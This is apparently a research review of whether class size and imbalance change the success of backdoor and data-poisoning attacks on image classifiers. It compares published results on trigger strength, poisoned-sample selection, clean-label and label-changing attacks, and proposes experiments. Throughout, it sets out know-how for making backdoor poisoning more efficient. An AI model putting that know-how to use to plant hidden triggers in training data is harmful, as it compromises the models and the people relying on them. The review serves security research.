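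The value of s in the last column falls about ninefold as the imbalance ratio rises, while ASR goes up. This is hard to reconcile with the view that s drives these attacks. Either s matters little here or something else outweighs it.

The network also gets fewer parameter updates on the imbalanced set, because that set is smaller. Lin and colleagues train for 50 passes over the data in batches of 128, which gives about 23,000 updates on the balanced set and about 2,500 at IR 200 (my calculation). A network with fewer updates may have learned the minority digits less well for that reason alone.

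Two of the nine attacks, SIG and Sleeper Agent, are clean-label attacks in their original form, so their poisoned images come from the target class. If Lin and colleagues ran them that way, the attacker didn't modify any minority digits, yet ASR rose by 9 and 20 points. In that case, the share of source images that carry the trigger couldn't have caused the increase, but the narrow margins of scarce source classes or majority bias still could have.

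An experiment to separate the effect of a large target from that of scarce sources would take fairly little compute. It would use the step set at IR 200, with 0 as the large class and 30 images of every other digit. Two images of each digit from 2 to 9, 16 in all, would be poisoned and relabeled as 0 in one run and as 1 in another. Both runs would have the same training images, sources and poisoning rate, but different target sizes. ASR should drop sharply when the target is 1 if majority bias explains the high ASR, and stay about as high if scarce sources explain it.

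The comparison is imperfect because s rises from 0.3% to about 35% when the target is small (own arithmetic), which should help the attacker. A drop in ASR would therefore be convincing evidence that the target's size matters, but no drop could mean either that size is irrelevant or that the higher s made up for the missing bias. A third training set with 30 images of every digit, including 0, would help because its source classes are just as small but it has no majority class. Each case also needs a clean-model baseline, and the experimenter should vary which digit is the target, since a 7 looks more like a 1 than like a 0.

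Lin and colleagues did aim some attacks at smaller classes, on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 0.3%. They kept ASR above 90% in all of them to test their detector, so the results can't show which target is easier. These attacks do show that a backdoor can succeed without majority bias. At IR 200, under the usual long-tailed rule, the smallest class has 25 images and the attacker has about 34 poisoned ones (own arithmetic), yet ASR is still above 90%.

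### Why a constant trigger might beat varied content

The variability argument is that the more varied a class is, the easier the trigger is to learn compared with the ordinary content. In a class of 5,000 cat pictures, the cats differ in colour, pose and background, so the network needs many features to recognise them all. Training lowers the loss fastest through simple, consistent cues, and the trigger is simple and looks the same every time.

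This argument makes the most sense for clean-label attacks, where the model can learn to predict a poisoned sample's label from its content instead of the trigger. In a label-changing attack, the content is less useful for predicting the assigned label, so the model is already more likely to rely on the trigger.

Variability and sample count are only loosely related. Collecting more photographs of a person over several years will probably add variety. But imbalance is usually created by deleting images at random from a benchmark, which leaves the expected variance of the class unchanged and only makes its coverage sparser. Such experiments therefore show little about the effect of variability, whatever they show about sample count.

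There is some mathematics on how the spread of the data affects an attack. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, who are a different team from the one behind *Attack of the Tails*, analyse a classifier with two classes. The attacker picks a random share p of the samples, shifts each by the same vector, which is the trigger, and labels them all as class 0. For simple losses such as absolute error, and for triggers that are long enough compared with the gap between the class means in the trigger's direction, they prove that

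backdoor risk ≤ (1/p) × (R + C × T).

Backdoor risk is the model's expected loss on triggered inputs, so the attacker wants it low. R is the model's expected loss on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and C is a constant. T measures how widely the samples in each class spread along the trigger's direction. In each class, some share of the samples lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from the class mean in that direction, and T is the larger of the two shares.

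With many common learning methods, R shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, but T doesn't, so with plenty of data the quality of the bound depends on the spread. For a trigger of length 8 and normally distributed classes, T is about 32% if the standard deviation along the trigger's direction is 2, about 4.6% if it is 1, and about 0.006% if it is 0.5 (own arithmetic).

Variation in the clean data along the trigger's direction makes the attack harder, because the shifted samples land among clean ones. Wang and colleagues show that for bell-shaped classes with a common covariance, the best trigger of a given length points in the direction where the clean data vary least. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily short trigger in that direction is enough. The corner of an MNIST image comes close to this because it is nearly always black.

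Variation in other directions doesn't enter T. A class can have extremely varied content and still be easy to attack, as long as its samples are similar where the trigger is placed. This is consistent with the variability argument but doesn't support it, because under the bound, varied content doesn't itself make an attack easier.

In one of the theorems, the trigger needed for a successful attack gets longer as the training set grows, but this doesn't imply that ASR falls. For bell-shaped data, the squared length of the trigger has to grow in proportion to ln n, where n is the size of the whole training set. Going from 100 samples to 5,000 would lengthen the required trigger by about 36%, if the constants stay the same (own arithmetic). Wang and colleagues call an attack successful only if the poisoned model's risk, on clean and on triggered inputs, is within a constant factor of a clean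 model's risk. A clean model improves as n grows, so the attacker has to meet a higher standard.

The bound has no separate terms for class sizes. The theory also treats p as fixed, and the factor 1/p is 333 at the 0.3% used on MNIST, so the bound is of little use for attacks that small. Wang and colleagues do not determine when an attack can succeed as p goes to zero.

They tested the theory on two simulated clouds of points in the plane, with 100 training samples and 20% poison. Errors on triggered inputs fell as the trigger got longer, and were lowest when it pointed at right angles to the line between the two class means. This was the low-variance direction, as the theory predicted. But it was also the only tested direction that moves samples neither towards nor away from the other class, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of variance.

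### Compact classes and a different kind of attack

Another theoretical study, *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), seems at first to support the opposite conclusion. It examines why some datasets resist poisoning even without a defence when the model is a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. The attacks are indiscriminate, meaning that the attacker uses no trigger and only wants the model to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

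Their bound on the poisoned model's error is again a sum of two terms. The first is the clean model's loss, which is small when the two classes are far apart and each is compact. The second is the poisoning budget times the loss that the most extreme permitted poison point could cause. It is small when the application's rules, such as a fixed range of pixel values, limit how extreme a poison point can be.

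Suya and colleagues then ran the best known attacks on several datasets, with poisoned samples equal to 3% of the clean ones. The results are for a linear support vector machine. Separation here is the distance between the class means along the clean model's weight vector, divided by the standard deviation in that direction.

| Dataset | Separation | Increase in test error (points) |
|---|---|---|
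| Adult (income) | 9.65 | 3.2 |
| MNIST, 6 against 9 | 6.92 | 2.7 |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 6.25 | 2.4 |
| Dogfish (dog and fish photographs) | 5.14 | 7.9 |
| MNIST, 4 against 9 | 4.44 | 6.6 |
| Enron (spam) | 1.18 | 31.9 |

The pattern is clear, although the reach of the poison points changes along with separation, and Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation. All MNIST digits have roughly 6,000 training images, yet the attacks did more than twice as much damage to the 4 versus 9 pair as to the 6 versus 9 pair. Sample count can't explain this difference, so it must come from the shape of the data.

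These results suggest that spread-out classes are fragile. Large classes would then be fragile too if they are more spread out, but that is doubtful, as we saw, and the link between spread and fragility doesn't carry over to backdoors without a change. Suya and colleagues measure spread along the direction that the classifier uses to tell the classes apart, while Wang and colleagues measure it along the direction of the trigger. A compact class can therefore resist indiscriminate poisoning, because its boundary is hard to move, and still be easy to backdoor, because it leaves a lot of empty space where a trigger stands out.

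### Variation that hides the trigger

Face recognition researchers have made nearly the opposite claim about variability. In *MakeupAttack*, Sun, Jing and colleagues (2024) propose a backdoor whose trigger is a style of makeup. They say attacks that work well on other images tend to be weaker on faces, partly because photographs of the same person differ so much in lighting, pose, expression, background and sharpness that a model may fail to detect a small trigger.

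This fits the bound by Wang and colleagues rather well. A trigger that slightly warps a face or changes its brightness alters the image in a direction in which photographs of one person already vary, so T is large. A bright patch in an otherwise plain corner would not have this problem. But Sun and colleagues give two other reasons why faces are hard to attack. People notice small changes to a face, and different people look alike, so poisoning lowers accuracy on clean images more. The second reason could weaken an attack even if variation had no effect. Comparing faces with other kinds of image also changes the number of classes and the number of samples in each, so we can't conclude from it that variation is responsible.

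The two claims about variability are compatible if the strength of the trigger determines which effect is larger. Varied content makes the class harder to learn, which favours any trigger the model can detect, but it also makes a faint trigger harder to detect. An experimenter could test this by giving every identity the same number of photographs, from a single session for some people and many occasions for others, and attacking both groups with a faint and a strong trigger. The faint trigger should work better on the single-session identities and the strong one on the varied identities. If the strong trigger works no better on the varied identities, the argument that variety makes large classes easier to backdoor loses its main support.

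## The case that sample count is not the cause

The arguments so far give class size a direct role in how well a model learns a class or how readily it predicts that class. The third view is that class size is only a proxy for other properties, such as which samples the attacker poisons, how strong the trigger is, and how similar the source and target classes are. To establish this, experiments would have to show that these properties change ASR when class size is fixed, and that class size has little effect when these properties are fixed. Most of the available experiments use classes of equal size, so they can only show that the other properties matter.

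### Some poisoned samples do more than others

Attackers usually choose at random which pictures to poison. Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, tested whether the choice makes a difference. They blended a trigger image into CIFAR-10 pictures at 15% strength, relabeled them as the target class, and counted "forgetting events" during training, in which the model assigns a poisoned picture to the target class at one check and to another class at the next.

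The model never forgot roughly 66% of the poisoned pictures, and these contributed little to the attack. When Xia and colleagues removed poisoned pictures starting with the least forgotten, the attack success rate barely fell until about 40% of the pictures were gone, whereas removing them at random lowered it from the start.

Their selection method trains a model on a random batch of poisoned pictures, throws out the half that the model forgot least, fills the gap with new random pictures, and repeats this ten times. The selected pictures reached the same ASR as random ones with 25% to 53% fewer poisoned samples on CIFAR-10, and 26% to 32% fewer on ImageNet-10, a set of ten classes from the ImageNet photograph collection. (These figures compare the best of three selections with the best of 30 random draws, which took the same computing time.)

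The number of poisoned samples, m, is only a rough measure of an attack's strength. That alone doesn't explain why one class would be easier to attack than another. Some classes would also have to supply more of the useful samples, and at first they seemed to. When the target was "truck", the method took more pictures from "automobile" than from any other class.

### A symptom, not a cause

Xia and colleagues tested whether this class mix explained the higher ASR. They randomly drew one new set of poisoned images in the same class proportions and another with equal numbers from each class. Over four target classes, with ten runs each, average ASR was between 95.4% and 95.8% for both mixes. They concluded that the class distribution is "a symptom, not a cause".

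The follow-up, *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023), repeated the test for all ten targets with a smaller network. Its success rates were lower, which makes it more informative, because an ASR of 95% leaves little room for improvement. The last three columns give ASR in per cent.

| Target | Most common source among selected samples | Random, even mix | Random, same mix as selected | Selected samples |
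|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Automobile (14.3%) | 83.1 | 83.6 | 91.0 |
| Automobile | Truck (19.6%) | 83.4 | 83.9 | 92.2 |
| Bird | Frog (14.2%) | 82.8 | 84.1 | 88.7 |
| Cat | Dog (15.1%) | 82.6 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| Deer | Horse (14.2%) | 82.6 | 82.3 | 88.2 |
| Dog | Cat (14.8%) | 83.8 | 83.6 | 90.5 |
| Frog | Cat (13.7%) | 84.0 | 82.6 | 90.7 |
| Horse | Truck (15.0%) | 83.5 | 84.7 | 91.9 |
| Ship | Truck (16.1%) | 81.9 | 82.9 | 88.7 |
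| Truck | Automobile (18.8%) | 84.0 | 83.7 | 90.8 |

Copying the class mix of the selected samples raised the attack success rate for five targets and lowered it for the other five, never by more than 1.4 points. Using the selected samples themselves raised the rate by about 7 points on average (this report's calculation). Their advantage therefore seems to come from the individual images rather than the class mix.

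But CIFAR-10 is balanced, with 5,000 images in every class, so the test shows that the mix of source classes matters little but not whether class size matters. The mixes were also fairly similar. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the largest shift in the table raises one class's share from about 50 to about 98 of the 500 poisoned images. The random draw in the long-tailed example is far more uneven, with about 500 images from one class and 16 from another. A mix that helps the attack on automobiles and hurts it on frogs could also leave average ASR unchanged.

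The even-mix column is also some evidence against the third view. Across ten very different targets, ASR varies by only about 2 points, which is close to the variation between repeated runs. If the character of the target class mattered much in itself, one would expect ASR to vary more here.

A picture's usefulness to an attacker also depends on the trigger. Li and colleagues selected pictures using one trigger and then attacked with another. Pictures selected with a "Hello Kitty" image also worked well with other triggers, but pictures selected with a rainbow-coloured tube did not. A class full of useful samples for one attacker may therefore be ordinary for an attacker who uses a different trigger.

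### When the trigger is very faint

The class mix does seem to matter for fainter triggers. In *Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attacks*, Wei, He and colleagues (2025) ran the method of Xia and colleagues with triggers of decreasing strength and measured ASR for each source class. As the trigger got fainter, the method chose increasingly unequal numbers of pictures from the classes, and ASR became more uneven across them. On ImageNet-10, with a trigger blended in at 5% and a poisoning rate of 1%, overall ASR was 49.5%, but for several classes it was 30% or less.

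Wei and colleagues attribute the uneven ASR to the unequal selection. Their own method takes the same number of pictures from each class, and it raised overall ASR to 57.5%, with every class above 50%. But it also chooses pictures by estimating how much each poisoned picture would lower the model's loss on test-like pictures containing the trigger, and it considers only pictures close to their class average in feature space. The improvement could come from any of these changes.

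A further experiment, with a trigger at 10% strength, tested equal selection across classes and the restriction to typical pictures separately. Equal selection by itself raised ASR from 64.5% to 67.3% on ImageNet-10, and from 79.9% to 81.9% on RAF-DB, a set of faces sorted by expression. Restricting the search to typical pictures, without equal selection, raised ASR to 68.9% and 83.2%. The class mix had some effect, but the choice of pictures within each class had a larger one. These overall figures don't show how much equal selection evened out ASR between classes.

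Xia and colleagues blended in their trigger at 15% opacity, which may be why the mix of poisoned images made no difference in their results. A clearly visible trigger learned on images of automobiles can also work on images of frogs, while a faint one may only work on the kinds of image that contained it during training.

This result mostly supports the view that class size is a stand-in for another cause. ImageNet-10 has about 1,300 images per class, so differences in class size can't explain why ASR was so low for some classes. But the proposed explanation, the number of poisoned images from each source class, is also a count. If so, class size would affect ASR in an imbalanced dataset, because an attacker who sampled at random would poison more images from larger classes. An attacker who took equal numbers from each class could remove much of that effect.

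### Trigger size against poisoning rate

A larger trigger can make up for a small amount of poison. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained more than 11,000 backdoored models to compare the effects of the trigger's size, position and colour and of the poisoning rate. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and started from pretrained networks, keeping most layers fixed. The main trigger was a coloured square whose sides were 4%, 6% or 8% as long as the image's, and the poisoning rates ran from 0.5% to 2%.

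For a ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1%, enlarging the square trigger from 6% to 8% raised ASR from 40% to more than 90%. The larger trigger covers 78% more area (own arithmetic). Abad and colleagues conclude that trigger size contributes more to ASR than the poisoning rate does.

Such a ranking depends on the ranges tested. Trigger area and poisoning rate each varied by a factor of four, but there is no common scale for comparing a doubling of one with a doubling of the other. The results show more clearly that the two interact. Raising the poisoning rate could greatly increase ASR with a small square trigger, but it made almost no difference with a large one. Two much subtler attacks also depended heavily on the rate. SSBA (called ISSBA in the MNIST results above) reached an ASR of at most 50% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and at most 90% at 2%. WaNet, which warps the image, reached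 at most 12% and 59% at the same rates.

Trigger strength helps explain why experiments on class size disagree. A trigger strong enough to work with very few poisoned samples will have a high attack success rate (ASR) in large and small classes alike. If the trigger is weak, ASR will depend on the number of poisoned samples, which often changes with class size.

The TinyImageNet results are evidence against s, the share of target-label samples that are poisoned, as the main cause. Each class makes up 0.5% of the training set, so a poisoning rate of 2% gives an s of about 80% (own arithmetic), compared with about 17% on CIFAR-10. Yet with the square in a corner, ASR on TinyImageNet was around 0% in most cases and reached at most about 40%, with a large green square. Moving the square to the middle of the image made the attack work without changing class size or s.

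The frozen layers may be part of the reason, because a network can't learn to use a corner patch if those layers barely respond to it. Abad and colleagues found that backdoors are easier to plant when the victim trains the whole network from scratch. Still, a high poison share is not enough for an attack to succeed.

### How close the classes lie

Similarity between classes is harder to assess, partly because "distance" has several meanings in this literature. Wu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, propose that the most useful poisoned samples are those far from the target class. They train a model on poisoned data for a few passes and then give each poisoned picture the score

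RD = √( Σ_k (f_k − y_k)² ),

where f_k is the model's probability for class k, and y_k is 1 for the target class and 0 for all others. The score is 0 if the model is certain of the target and about 1.41 if it is certain of another class.

At the lowest of five poisoning rates on CIFAR-10, poisoning randomly selected images gave an ASR of 85.7%, while poisoning high-scoring images gave between 91.1% and 95.3%, depending on how the scoring model was trained. Random selection reached 92.7% when the poisoning rate was 57% higher, so selecting by score helped roughly as much as adding half again as many poisoned samples.

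This may still be compatible with the results of Xia and colleagues, whose method favoured automobiles when the target was "truck". Their score measures how far the model is from predicting the target class when the trigger is added to a particular picture, not how much two classes look alike, and it can be large for an automobile too. When the scoring model trained for more than 15 passes, the selected pictures did worse than random ones, because the model had fitted most of the influential pictures and they no longer had high scores.

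Attacks with many targets provide better evidence on similarity. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) groups similar source classes and assigns each group a target according to distance. With 20 targets on CIFAR-100, where all 100 classes are the same size, the grouping mattered much more than the choice of target. Replacing the similarity groups with random ones lowered ASR by about 24 points, while assigning the targets at random lowered it by less than 1 point. With 100 targets, the loss from random assignment grew to about 7 points.

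A clean model already confuses similar classes more often, so the baseline problem arises here too. It also affects *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), which uses real objects as triggers. Of the two source classes it compares, the paper reports a higher ASR for the one whose distinctive features the object hides. But a clean model's loss on triggered pictures of that class was also much higher, so some of the apparent successes may have been ordinary mistakes.

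### Group size measured directly

Rose, Suya and Evans come closest to testing group size against other explanations in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*. They attacked thousands of groups of different sizes and looked for properties that predicted how much poison each attack needed. The attacks used no trigger, like those of Jagielski and colleagues, and the models were linear support vector machines that sort inputs into two classes.

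They defined the difficulty of attacking a group as the smallest number of poisoned samples that made the model misclassify half of the group, divided by the number of clean training samples. They measured this for 12,317 groups in simulated two-dimensional data and 2,736 groups in the Adult income data, and compared it with four properties of each group: its size, the clean model's accuracy and loss on it, and what they call the model loss difference.

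To get the last of these, one looks for the model that misclassifies at least half of the group while fitting the clean training data as well as possible. The model loss difference is

L(that model) − L(clean model),

with both losses taken over all the clean training data. It is small if a model can get the group wrong without getting much else wrong.

Only the model loss difference correlated strongly with attack difficulty, in both the simulated and the Adult data. Group size alone had no significant correlation. In one simulated dataset, two groups of similar size lay about equally far from the decision boundary, and the clean model classified both perfectly, yet attacking one required twice as many poisoned samples as attacking the other. Rose and colleagues explain this by each group's position relative to the rest of the data. If other clean samples surround a group, moving the boundary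 past it also misclassifies those samples, which pull the boundary back during training.

This is the best evidence for the third view, but it has weaknesses. The attack steers the trained model towards a chosen target model, and the loss difference comes from the same set of target models, so some correlation is built in. The loss difference may also partly reflect group size, because misclassifying half of a large group adds more to the total loss than misclassifying half of a small one. Rose and colleagues tested each property separately and note that combinations of the weak predictors might still predict difficulty.

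They also left out groups that the clean model already misclassified at least half the time, which by my calculation was 44% of the simulated groups. This was sensible, since misclassifying those groups takes no poison. But if the model more often learns small groups badly, this exclusion removes one of the main ways size could matter.

Finally, a linear model has a single flat boundary, so an attacker can rarely change its predictions for one group without affecting the neighbours. A deep network can fit an isolated group much more freely, so the neighbours may protect that group less. A trigger makes isolation even easier, because triggered inputs can lie far from all the clean data.

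### What count still limits

When Lin and colleagues made MNIST more imbalanced, the attack success rate rose. They changed only the number of images per class and kept the digits, triggers and poisoning rate the same, so class similarity and trigger strength cannot explain the rise. Ordinary errors and scarce source classes may explain it, but both result from the sample counts. Changing the number of samples in a class can therefore change the attack success rate, even if it does so entirely through other properties.

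Sample count also limits an attacker's choice of which samples to poison. Li and colleagues tested attackers who could select from only part of CIFAR-10. Their original selection method beat random selection by an average of 5.2 points with all the training data available, but by only 2.6 points with a quarter of it (own arithmetic). That quarter still contained 12,500 pictures. A clean-label attacker whose target class has 100 pictures can choose only among those 100, and has no choice if the attack poisons all of them.

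Choosing which pictures to poison more carefully can't fully make up for a small class. Suppose a clean-label attack needs 500 randomly chosen pictures, but the class contains only about 100. The largest saving that Xia and colleagues measured was 59%, in tests where the attacker did not know the victim's training setup. Even if that saving also held for this kind of attack, the attacker would still need 205 pictures.

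## How many poisoned samples an attacker can place in each class

A small target class limits how many samples a clean-label attacker can poison, but not how many a label-changing attacker can add. If the number of poisoned samples matters, class size should affect the two attackers differently. Pang and colleagues tested this most directly by aiming both kinds of attack at classes of different sizes.

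### Large, medium and small targets

The two training sets were CIFAR10-LT, the long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an IR of 50 from the earlier example, and CIFAR100-LT, a version of CIFAR-100 with an IR of 10, whose class sizes fall from 500 images to 50. In CIFAR10-LT, the large third has three classes with 5,000 to about 2,100 images each, the medium third has three with about 1,360 to 570, and the small third has four with about 370 to 100 (own arithmetic).

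The label-changing attacks, WaNet and the input-aware backdoor (IAB), which generates a different trigger for each picture, each poison 10% of the whole training set. The two clean-label attacks, label-consistent and SIG, each poison half of the target class in CIFAR10-LT and 80% of it in CIFAR100-LT. The label-consistent attack disturbs the object in each picture to make it harder to recognise and adds a small checkerboard to each corner. SIG overlays a wave pattern on the whole picture.

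The 2026 supplement by Pang and colleagues adds results for a different type of network, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and for ImageNet10-LT, a long-tailed set of ImageNet photographs. Each cell below gives ASR in per cent for large, medium and small targets, in that order.

| Attack | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | CIFAR10-LT, pretrained transformer | ImageNet10-LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
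| WaNet (label-changing) | 95.1 / 95.8 / 96.6 | 92.6 / 93.3 / 92.7 | 94.7 / 95.5 / 96.1 | 30.4 / 35.2 / 17.8 |
| IAB (label-changing) | 93.5 / 92.3 / 93.9 | 98.1 / 98.2 / 97.7 | 95.5 / 97.3 / 95.7 | 91.8 / 98.9 / 98.7 |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 86.7 / 94.8 / 33.7 | 41.0 / 46.6 / 4.6 | 18.1 / 29.1 / 0.5 | not reported |
| SIG (clean-label) | 90.8 / 84.6 / 41.4 | 95.5 / 92.2 / 90.1 | 56.1 / 31.2 / 3.6 | 84.7 / 48.2 / 6.2 |

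Small target classes are the hardest for clean-label attacks in every column. Within a column, the poisoned share of the target class is the same for all sizes, so it can't explain the drop, but the number of poisoned pictures changes. In CIFAR10-LT it averages about 1,700 for large targets, 470 for medium ones and 110 for small ones (own arithmetic). Between large and medium targets, SIG lost 6 points and the label-consistent attack gained 8. Between medium and small targets, they lost 43 and 61 points respectively. Both attacks seem to need a minimum number of poisoned pictures, somewhere between one hundred and a few hundred. Pang and colleagues also attribute the failures to the small number of samples available in small classes.

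Majority bias is another possible explanation, because it works against small target classes. This design can't separate the two explanations, because the number of clean pictures and the number of poisoned ones fall together. An experimenter could separate them by poisoning exactly 50 pictures in each target class. If the number of poisoned pictures explains the result, the attack should then do equally badly in every target class.

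Class content is also tied to class size here, because Pang and colleagues shrink the classes in index order. Airplanes, automobiles and birds are always large; cats, deer and dogs are medium; and frogs, horses, ships and trucks are small. When Li and colleagues attacked a balanced CIFAR-10, ASR was nearly the same for all ten targets. They used a label-changing attack, but the result still makes it unlikely that content explains a drop of 50 points. Content could explain why the label-consistent attack did best on medium targets, where the lead over large ones is only 8 points.

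The 2026 supplement also divides CIFAR10-LT another way, into two large, three medium and five small classes. The pattern is the same, with ASRs on large, medium and small targets of 87.3%, 93.7% and 34.3% for the label-consistent attack and 91.8%, 85.9% and 44.6% for SIG. However, this table contains mistakes. For WaNet and IAB, the overall ASR on small targets is lower than the ASR on each of the three source groups it averages, which is impossible, so I would rely on the division into thirds.

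### What near-perfect scores hide

For label-changing attacks, the size of the target class has almost no visible effect on attack success rate (ASR). On CIFAR10-LT, WaNet's ASR is 1.5 points higher for small target classes than for large ones, and IAB's is less than half a point higher. Pang and colleagues attribute WaNet's increase to poisoned samples dominating the small target classes.

When success rates are close to 100%, a gap of a few percentage points can be a large relative difference in failures. WaNet failed on 4.9% of triggered pictures when the target was large and on 3.4% when it was small, which is about 31% less often (own arithmetic). Ordinary mistakes also raise the measured success rate for large targets. When the target was large, the models classified only about 63% of clean pictures from the small classes correctly, and they probably assigned some of the remaining 37%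 to the largest classes without the trigger. Excluding those pictures would widen the advantage of small targets. However, the tables don't show the variation between runs, so the original 1.5-point difference may be noise.

Under this explanation, ASR in CIFAR100-LT should hardly differ between target classes, because poisoned samples far outnumber clean ones in every target class. The attacker has about 1,960 poisoned pictures, which make up about 80% of the samples with the target label when the target is the largest class and 98% when it is the smallest (own arithmetic). ASR is indeed almost the same across target classes.

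WaNet did much worse on ImageNet10-LT, so this result should be more informative about target size. Small targets had the lowest ASR, at 17.8%, compared with 30.4% for large ones. But the models misclassified about 64% of clean pictures from the small classes, so many of the successes against large targets may be ordinary errors. For triggered pictures from the large classes alone, where clean accuracy was 87% or 88%, ASR was 15.0% for a large target and 12.7% for a small one. The percentages suggest a test set of about 50 pictures per class and a single target class in each third (own inference), so a gap of 2 points means little. The result does not support the idea that small classes are easier to attack, and it only weakly supports the opposite.

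Pang and colleagues also varied the trigger's strength in their own attack, which blends a learned pattern into each picture. They tested two target classes, airplanes (5,000 clean pictures) and deer (about 880).

| Trigger strength | ASR, airplane target (%) | ASR, deer target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5 | 19.2 |
| 5% | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| 10% | 98.2 | 97.3 |
| 15% | 98.5 | 98.9 |
| 20% | 99.1 | 98.1 |

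With the faintest trigger, the large target had twice the ASR of the medium one, deer, as majority bias predicts. This happened even though poison made up only 22% of the samples labelled as the large class, compared with about 61% for deer. Ordinary errors could account for much of the gap, because the models misclassified about a quarter of all clean pictures and probably favoured the largest class. At 5%, deer had the higher ASR. The experiment covers only two classes, but it shows why an attack that scores 97% everywhere is a poor test of the effect of class size.

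Control over training also matters. Pang and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the model and then gives it to the victim. IAB uses this control to train its trigger generator alongside the classifier, while the clean-label attacks need only altered data. The label-changing attacker therefore has more power as well as more samples, and someone who can only add images to a dataset shouldn't expect to match the results in the IAB row.

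All four attacks also ran with the training method CUDA, which flips, rotates or otherwise alters images, more strongly for classes the model already handles well. Strong alterations can damage a trigger. CUDA alters a clean-label sample as strongly as it alters the target class, and a relabeled sample as strongly as that sample's original class. This probably weakens clean-label attacks on large classes, which makes their sharp drop in success on small classes more striking.

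### Small source classes

The design also tests the earlier concern that rare classes might resist a trigger because a random draw poisons so few of their pictures. The cleanest comparison uses small target classes, which a model seldom predicts by mistake. With WaNet on CIFAR10-LT, the model assigned 95.1% of triggered pictures from large classes to a small target class, compared with 97.5% from medium classes and 97.2% from small ones. With IAB, the rates were 94.3%, 94.1% and 93.4%.

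Rare source classes were therefore about as easy to attack as common ones, even though the rarest class supplied perhaps 10 of the 1,400 poisoned pictures (my calculation). With a strong trigger, what the model learns from common classes seems to carry over to rare ones. Xia and colleagues likewise found that the mix of source classes made no difference when the trigger was clearly visible.

### Why SIG kept working on CIFAR-100

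On CIFAR100-LT, the label-consistent attack's success rate fell to 4.6% when the target class was small, while SIG's stayed at 90.1%. Both attacks poisoned 80% of the target class, or about 40 to 86 images in a small class (own calculation), so a shortage of poisoned samples can't explain why only the label-consistent attack failed.

For CIFAR100-LT, Pang and colleagues doubled the amplitude of SIG's wave pattern from 20 to 40. They also halved the amount by which the label-consistent attack could change each pixel to disturb the object, from 16 to 8 brightness levels out of 255. A weaker disturbance makes the model less likely to rely on the checkerboards. SIG did better on small target classes in CIFAR100-LT (90.1%) than in CIFAR10-LT (41.4%), despite using fewer poisoned pictures on average. The stronger pattern is the obvious explanation, although the higher poisoned share and the milder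 imbalance may also have helped.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) re-ran several published attacks under common conditions. For an earlier form of the label-consistent attack, with 500 poisoned pictures and CIFAR-10 as the training set, lowering the pixel limit from 16 to 8 reduced the success rate from 86% to 10%. The limit in this version also applied to the trigger, so lowering it made the trigger fainter too, and the drop probably overstates the effect of the weaker disturbance alone. Still, the change Pang and colleagues made could plausibly explain why the attack reached only 41.0% on CIFAR100-LT even for large targets.

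The number of poisoned images an attack needs depends on its trigger. About 60 were enough for a strong wave pattern, while about 110 were too few for a fainter one. Any threshold for the number of samples applies only to the attack and setting in which it was measured.

### A constant share and a growing number

Schwarzschild and colleagues compared number with share more directly by holding the share of poisoned pictures at 1% while increasing the CIFAR-10 training set from 500 to 50,000 pictures. All the poisoned pictures come from one class, so with ten equal classes they make up 10% of that class at every training-set size (own arithmetic).

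The tests covered two clean-label backdoors and two attacks without a trigger. The hidden-trigger backdoor alters pictures so that the network's features for them resemble those of pictures with the trigger, but the altered pictures don't show the trigger. The two triggerless attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, aim to make the network misclassify one chosen picture. Success is the percentage of trials in which the attack worked.

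| Poisoned pictures | Training pictures | Label-consistent | Hidden trigger | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 5.9 | 26 | 46.3 | 100 |
| 25 | 2,500 | 2.0 | 43 | 66.7 | 98 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 9.8 | 50 | 62.8 | 88 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3.9 | 55 | 72.0 | 82 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 4.0 | 56 | 76.0 | 76 |
| 300 | 30,000 | 30.0 | 59 | 71.7 | 55.1 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 68.0 | 62 | 80.4 | 42.9 |
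| 500 | 50,000 | 92.0 | 53 | 78.0 | 26 |

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that a percentage alone doesn't describe an attacker's budget, because the attacks don't follow a common trend. The error bars are around 5 to 7 points, so small changes mean little. But the label-consistent attack rises from 4% to 92% and convex polytope falls from 100% to 26%, which are far larger changes.

The label-consistent attack hardly worked with 200 or fewer poisoned pictures, but its success rose steeply between 200 and 500. In CIFAR10-LT, it was weak with 50 to 184 and strong with about 285 to 680. The two experiments differ in training method, poisoned share and imbalance, so the agreement may be partly coincidence. But within each experiment the poisoned share stayed fixed while the number of poisoned pictures changed, and the attack began to work once there were a few hundred.

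The two backdoor experiments also train the victim differently. The label-consistent experiment trains a network from scratch on 500 pictures, so the network learns poor features for everything, including the trigger. The hidden-trigger experiment retrains only the last layer of a network already trained on all of CIFAR-10. This may be why five poisoned pictures achieved 26% success in one experiment and almost none in the other.

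Adding more poisoned samples doesn't always make an attack more successful. In another test, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the training set at 2,500 pictures, with 250 per class, and raised the number of poisoned pictures from 50 to 250, at which point the attacker had altered a whole class. The victim retrained the last layer of a network that had learned its features from CIFAR-100. The success rate of feature collision rose from 23% to 93%, but the label-consistent backdoor fell from 5% to 1% and the hidden trigger rose only from 7% to 10%. When the network's features don't detect a trigger, as with the corner squares in Abad and colleagues' experiments, the number of pictures that carry it makes little difference.

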